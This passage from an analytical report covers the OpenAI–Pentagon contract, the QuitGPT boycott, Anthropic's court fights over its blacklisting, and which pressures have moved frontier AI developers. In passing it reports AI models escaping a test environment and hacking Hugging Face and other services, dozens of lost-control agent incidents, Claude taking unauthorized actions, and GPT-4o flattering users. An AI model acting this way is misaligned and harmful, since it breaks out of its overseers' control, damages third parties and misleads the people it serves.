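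The original wording left a large gap because US authorities can lawfully buy phone location records and other personal data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse such data in bulk could amount to mass surveillance. Over the weekend, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company couldn't protect against agencies buying the data. Agencies can still buy it under the new terms, but the Pentagon may not deliberately use OpenAI's models to track Americans with it. Anthropic had reportedly sought a similar guarantee.

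According to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the new language a significant improvement regarding surveillance but said it did not address autonomous weapons. The weapons clause depends partly on Pentagon policy, and Bullock said the Pentagon can change that policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the policy as it stood at signing. It also says its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself.

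Even the surveillance terms are open to interpretation. They prohibit "intentional" surveillance, so the Pentagon could say it had collected Americans' data by accident. They also apply "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as allowing anything already legal. Outsiders can't check the rest of the contract, because OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the full text. The Intercept (2026) noted that it was therefore unclear whether the exclusion of intelligence agencies was binding.

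It is also uncertain whether the two sides ever signed the amendment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had agreed on its language but had not formally signed it, and no public document since then seems to confirm that they did.

Contract papers released that September, after The Intercept sued for them, raised further doubts. The outlet's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one version described special models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this and promised to provide the correct version later. In the contract OpenAI signed on 27 February, the equivalent passage is blacked out. The dispute matters because OpenAI had told the public that its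 models' own safeguards would help enforce its limits.

### What the boycott numbers count

The most quoted figure is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, as measured by the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Uninstalls therefore nearly quadrupled in a day. The figure doesn't measure the share of users who left, and removing the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

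QuitGPT's totals come from the organisers and mix several kinds of support. In February, the campaign claimed 700,000 supporters on its website, while TechRadar reported just over 17,000 signed pledges to cancel. The March figure of 2.5 million combined people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared the boycott on social media, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. By June, the campaign claimed 4 million, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

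In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the campaign, the organisers claimed that 4.5 million people had joined but estimated that only about 200,000, fewer than one in twenty, had cancelled a subscription.

OpenAI reported 50 million paying subscribers in early 2026 and said at the end of March that its revenue was about $2 billion a month. The table shows the revenue OpenAI would have lost if each person who cancelled had been paying $20 a month.

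| Cancelled subscriptions | Lost each month | Share of subscribers | Share of monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (the organisers' estimate) | $4 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 million (everyone in the March total) | $50 million | 5% | 2.5% |

The second row is an upper bound for March, since it counts people who only shared a post as paying customers who left. Even at that bound, the loss over a year would be $600 million, or about 4% of the $14 billion that Bregman expected OpenAI to lose without a boycott. At $2 billion a month, OpenAI would earn $24 billion in a year, so the campaign's claim that it was losing three times what it earned looks badly out of date.

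Most of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid nothing. At least until OpenAI could show these users advertisements, it saved money when one left, because it no longer had to answer their questions. But it also lost a possible future customer, and counts of cancellations don't include people who decided not to subscribe.

Cancellations by institutions could matter more than those by individuals. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract with OpenAI that the organisers valued at over $1 million a year. Losing it would cost OpenAI as much as losing more than 4,000 individual subscribers.

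### Who persuaded OpenAI to amend the deal

OpenAI's response took three days, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the different pressures on the company. On Saturday night, Altman said on X that the deal was rushed and that "the optics don't look good". On Monday, he told staff in a message that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and announced the new language.

Users were visibly angry by then. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store for the first time, overtaking ChatGPT much as Lyft had overtaken Uber during #DeleteUber. Executives could see the uninstalls as they happened, and nobody knew how long they would continue. But users mostly objected to the deal as a whole or to OpenAI's politics, and probably few were asking for a clause about data brokers.

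Employees' complaints were closer to the changes OpenAI made. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter backing Anthropic, according to Townhall. Leo Gao, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, called the contract's apparent restrictions "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report back to them. Altman originally wrote his explanation for employees and later posted it publicly, which suggests he was particularly worried about them.

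Lawyers, journalists and other outside critics probably had the most influence on the new wording. They had spent the weekend asking about purchased data and intelligence agencies, and the amendment addressed both. The Decoder credited the change to employees' questions and users' cancellations. A reasonable guess is that users and staff made Altman want to act quickly, and the critics showed him what to fix.

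OpenAI also lost no known revenue by making the change. It kept the contract, and the Pentagon had said it regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and didn't plan to use the models for it. The Pentagon had reason to agree too, because it had just banned one leading supplier and would have struggled if it lost a second. A demand that OpenAI leave the contract would have been much harder to grant, because OpenAI would have given up a deal worth up to $200 million over two years and might have faced the same treatment as Anthropic.

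### ChatGPT's growth and its falling market share

ChatGPT kept growing after the boycott and had a billion monthly users by June 2026, but its share of the chatbot market fell below half over the same period. Uber's sales similarly grew in 2017 while it lost market share to Lyft.

The QuitGPT boycott can't have caused most of ChatGPT's decline in market share, because most of that decline happened before the boycott began. The research firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, Financial News reported.

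Google's Gemini gained about 10 points in Apptopia's figures over those twelve months, a little under half of the 24 points ChatGPT lost. The growth of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, equals most of the rest. Few people would have chosen Grok to protest against donations to Trump, so those users probably had other reasons. Market shares also don't measure how many individuals switched.

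ChatGPT was already losing about two points a month before the boycott. Crediting the campaign with a lasting effect would require evidence that the decline sped up after February and that Claude, rather than Gemini, gained from it. No published analysis seems to have separated the boycott's effect from the existing decline. Claude's place at the top of the App Store shows that many people tried it that weekend, but not how many kept using it or stopped using ChatGPT.

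### How the courts ruled on Anthropic's blacklisting

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and received opposite rulings. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order on 26 March, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

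Lin found the evidence inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, relying heavily on the government's own behaviour. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon was running it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Agencies later talked to Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

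On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Lin's ruling stayed in effect.

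On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The full court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Nine months after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic has won against one designation, but the other still stands.

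### QuitGPT after the Pentagon deal

QuitGPT kept recruiting through the spring and had organisers at Harvard, Stanford and several other universities. The business professor Scott Galloway, who had been urging people to cancel technology subscriptions, refocused his campaign on ChatGPT. News coverage seems to have faded after June. There is no public record of OpenAI's executives promising to stop political spending, and the company has published no figures on cancellations.

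A broader boycott may be starting for a different reason. In September, the AI critic Gary Marcus called on the public to boycott all generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that the leading companies were knowingly taking enormous risks without public consent or a serious plan to control them. QuitGPT could send its supporters to Claude, but Marcus's complaint also covers Anthropic, so anyone who agrees with it would have to give up chatbots from all the big developers.

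OpenAI may provide better evidence on QuitGPT. The company was considering a stock market listing in June, which would require it to tell investors about serious risks to its business, as Uber did about #DeleteUber in 2019.

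## Which kinds of pressure work on frontier AI developers

Since 2024, AI developers under outside pressure have dropped a contract clause, left a nonprofit in control of a company, restored a popular model and published an overdue safety report. No campaign appears to have delayed or stopped a model's training. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

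### Who has influence over each company

The table shows what each kind of pressure needed to work on the platforms and whether the three developers meet that condition.

| Pressure from | What it needed on the platforms | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Direct payment and an easy switch | Met | Met for a small part of revenue | Easy switch, but little revenue at stake |
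| Business customers | Large buyers with somewhere else to go | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Employees | A believable threat that many would leave | Met in 2023 | Untested | Not met in 2026 |
| Outside experts | A way to test the company's claims | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Regulators | A law or order that already binds the company | Met | Met | Met |

Chatbot users resemble Uber's riders more than Facebook's users. They can leave without losing touch with their friends, and when subscribers cancel, the developer soon loses their fees. They may lose saved conversations and whatever the chatbot has stored about them, but a rival chatbot can answer their next question about as well.

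OpenAI is the most exposed of the three to pressure from its users. The investment firm InterCapital estimates that consumers supply most of OpenAI's revenue, while businesses supply about 85% of Anthropic's. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) puts Anthropic's business share at 80%. Google can fund DeepMind's research from advertising and cloud computing, so cancelled Gemini subscriptions would hardly affect it. But even at OpenAI, the QuitGPT boycott cost only about 0.2% of monthly revenue, based on its organisers' estimate of cancellations.

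Businesses have much more influence over Anthropic. The research site Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average large customer paid about $2.2 million, and the average small one about $230. Losing 21 average large customers would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about as much as losing 200,000 average small ones.

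Those large customers could switch, since several companies sell comparable models, but so far most are buying more. PitchBook estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this a slowdown and blamed it partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models, data-retention problems with another, and the strength of OpenAI's new model, Astra.

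These complaints are like those of YouTube's advertisers in 2017, who wanted to protect their own brands. A bank that uses Claude has good reason to demand better handling of its data, but much less reason to demand slower training, which would delay the better models it hopes to buy. Advertisers have little to withdraw yet, because OpenAI only began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

A boycott would also take a long time to threaten Anthropic's survival. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue, and King found that companies with spare cash were better able to withstand a boycott. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so it needs to keep growing.

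### What employees and experts can do

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that they could put strong pressure on the company. After the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. He was back within five days. Protests at Google over its Pentagon deal involved a far smaller share of the workforce. But major investors in OpenAI also wanted Altman back, so the episode doesn't show that employees could force the company to give up a profitable plan.

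Staff who worry about safety have more often left a few at a time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) listed four recent departures from OpenAI, including the heads of ethics and safety systems. Such exits can embarrass a company, but they also remove the people best placed to object next time, as Hirschman warned. Google lost Jeff Dean and two other leading AI researchers within a year and kept developing Gemini.

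Anthropic's employees will have a formal vote, which Google's employees lack. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, staff other than the founders will receive special shares that can vote on a few matters. The founders' shares will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a trust with no financial stake in the company will choose most of the directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together could overrule that trust. This makes the employees useful allies for the founders but gives them no obvious way to overrule the founders.

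Outside experts stopped Apple's photo scanning partly because they could obtain the software and break it. They can also question a released chatbot and publish its failures, but they can't watch a developer test an unreleased model without the company's permission. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision) during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

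The testing group METR has nevertheless told Congress something about these private tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators would see much more than Apple's critics could, but they would depend on Anthropic for access.

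### Demands from cheapest to most expensive

This ranking is only approximate, because the same company can readily accept one demand and refuse to consider another, depending on the cost. A policy change can cost a company nothing, or it can cost it a large government contract.

| Demand | What the company gives up | Main AI case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish information | Staff time and some secrecy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Google published late |
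| Change a contract or policy | Control, and sometimes revenue | OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024, and restructuring, 2025 | OpenAI backed down on the first and compromised on the second |
| Withhold or restore a product | Sales, or the cost of running an old model | GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI restored it for six months |
| Slow or stop training | Future products and its place among rivals | Open letter, 2023 | No developer paused in response |

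#### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had joined other developers in promising to be open about how they assessed dangerous capabilities. Google called the release experimental and said a report would come later. About three weeks after the release, it published a short report that critics said left out important safety details.

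PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter it had organised, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise. They wanted Google to publish safety reports when it released models and explain how outsiders had tested those models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

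The following November, Google published a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model. This met part of the demand, and publishing a few weeks earlier required little of Google. PauseAI may have helped, but by then California had passed a law that would soon require every large developer to publish such reports.

#### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign even though he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

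Altman apologised the day after the story appeared and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week, the company promised not to, and released most former employees from the ban on criticising it. OpenAI does not appear to have brought the threat back.

Former staff and a journalist who had documents applied the pressure in the same week that two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned. OpenAI needed to keep hiring researchers, who had good reason to care about their shares. Conceding cost OpenAI almost no money but made future criticism more likely.

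#### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, it announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control in exchange for shares. A coalition of charities and other groups objected that this would give investors assets meant for the public. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate and have the charitable assets moved to independent nonprofits.

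OpenAI needed the cooperation of Bonta, who oversees charitable assets in California, and Kathleen Jennings, who was attorney general in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, to restructure. Delay would have been expensive, because SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general also used the review to raise other concerns. According to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, they met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to the company about reports of ChatGPT harming children.

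The attorneys general let the restructuring proceed that October. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares. Bonta also signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting.

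The coalition didn't get the assets moved to independent charities, and OpenAI still got a structure that made it easier to raise money. But the nonprofit would probably have lost control if the two officials had lacked the power to block or delay the plan. Keeping the nonprofit in control was the largest of the four concessions, and the only one that depended on a regulator's consent.

#### The return of GPT-4o

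On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model seemed cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. Altman later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

Users could threaten to cancel, and OpenAI could satisfy them by bringing back GPT-4o, a model it already had. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

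Users' demands don't necessarily make a product safer. Critics accused GPT-4o of flattering people and agreeing with harmful ideas, but some users valued its warmth. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI with claims much like those they had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). States suing the company say its chatbots pretend to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, including teenagers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

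There is no comparable case of campaigners making a developer withhold a leading new model. OpenAI delayed Astra in 2026, but for its own reasons.

### Whether pressure has ever stopped training

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter asking every AI developer to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no major developer announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the letter. He said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, but he didn't present this as a concession.

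In September 2025, protesters held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the strikers, Michaël Trazzi, asked Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies did too. Hassabis did not make that promise during the strike, and neither company stopped developing more powerful models.

OpenAI announced a pause in training in August 2026, the month after its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after the hacks, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold.

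OpenAI's second reason to slow down was early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That policy calls for safeguards during a model's development as well as after its release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

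Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a British government test. It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Both companies were responding mainly to what their own models had done. Hugging Face had told OpenAI about the attack, and other companies' systems were still at risk, so OpenAI had little choice but to respond. California's law may also have influenced OpenAI, since by then it required the company to follow its published safety policy. But the state's formal investigation and lawsuit came after the pause, and neither company attributed its decision to campaigners.

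The pauses were short. By late October customers were using Astra, and it was good enough to hurt Anthropic's growth. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, still saw OpenAI's pause as a good sign. According to Axios, she argued that the aim should be giving developers "enough time" to make their models reasonably safe, not imposing a fixed delay. That demand is easier to meet than a permanent stop, and these two companies have now met it briefly and voluntarily.

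### Whether safety promises now bind developers

The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 order against Facebook turned the company's privacy promises into duties that the agency could enforce with fines. California has partly done the same for AI developers with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law to regulate frontier developers.

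SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, a developer can therefore be fined for breaking a promise in its plan even without an earlier settlement, which Facebook's critics could not have counted on in 2011. But the developer writes the plan itself and can change it if it publishes its reasons, whereas Facebook could not rewrite the 2012 order. Such changes can be large, as in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind.

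The Midas Project, a watchdog group that checks whether AI companies keep their promises, soon tried to use the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The company said the plan's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that the law required very little, since companies could choose their own plans and only had to follow them and describe them honestly.

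California's first big case against OpenAI relies on older laws. Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could use it to enforce the duties in those laws.

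Bonta's allegations resemble those the FTC made against Facebook. He says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, then "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and heavily edited messages.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't rebut the state's allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

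The possible fine depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. California can seek $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI company and its parent foundation. The total would be $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if the judge counted a violation for each of a million misled users. Under SB 53, 80 violations could cost at most $80 million, or little more than one day of OpenAI's revenue at its March 2026 rate.

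SB 53's incident-reporting rules also have a gap. As passed, the law requires a developer to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving the company in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents may have met neither test. A separate group of 15 states has asked OpenAI to be more open about what happened, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

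A court order could matter more than a fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. The court could punish OpenAI if it disobeyed. Such an order would resemble Facebook's order more closely than SB 53 does. The 2025 restructuring agreement already resembles Facebook's order in one way, because OpenAI signed it with a regulator and can't rewrite it alone.

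### The case for and against copying the platform campaigns

Campaigners often argue that AI developers should face the same rules and public pressure as other businesses. Business Insider reported that Ella Hughes, an organiser, complained at PauseAI's protest in London that AI companies were "less regulated than sandwich shops". She argued that if Google got away with breaking its promise, other developers would conclude that their own promises didn't matter.

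Four nonprofits made a much larger demand in November 2026, when they sued in a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states that "Defendants must be stopped." One of the four nonprofits, the Heat Initiative, had earlier pressed Apple to search iCloud for images of child abuse.

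Like Apple's critics in 2021, the nonprofits cite the companies' own statements against them. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and similar warnings from Altman and Elon Musk. These statements make it harder for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But to win, the nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge that the law allows a court to halt much of an industry, and the court has not yet ruled.

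The platform campaigns may be a poor guide, partly because one AI developer stopping may not make anyone safer. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, used this argument to explain why the company dropped its promise to pause alone. According to Firstpost, he told an interviewer that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

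Kaplan's argument points to a real difference between AI developers and companies like Uber and Apple, though he wasn't discussing those companies. When Apple dropped photo scanning, its customers got what the critics wanted for them, whatever other phone makers did. If Anthropic stopped training while OpenAI continued, the public would still face most of the danger. Google's employees had a similar problem when other contractors took over Project Maven. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep training, and it doesn't justify refusing smaller demands, such as disclosing incidents or letting departing staff speak freely, which one developer can meet even if no rival does.

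Amodei now supports slowing AI development, but not unilaterally. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary steps. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company would let in outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. By his account, Anthropic also told investors in the filing that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI could help build better AI.

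An AI developer would give up less by slowing down if its rivals had to do the same. The students who would have paid to have everyone's TikTok accounts switched off, but wanted to be paid to leave by themselves, were in much the same position. Trazzi asked Hassabis for a joint slowdown, and the nonprofits named five developers in one lawsuit. However, no single developer can grant a demand for a joint slowdown.

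A law or court order could bind all the American developers at once. But President Trump has favoured rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China, and a California court could not easily stop Chinese developers.
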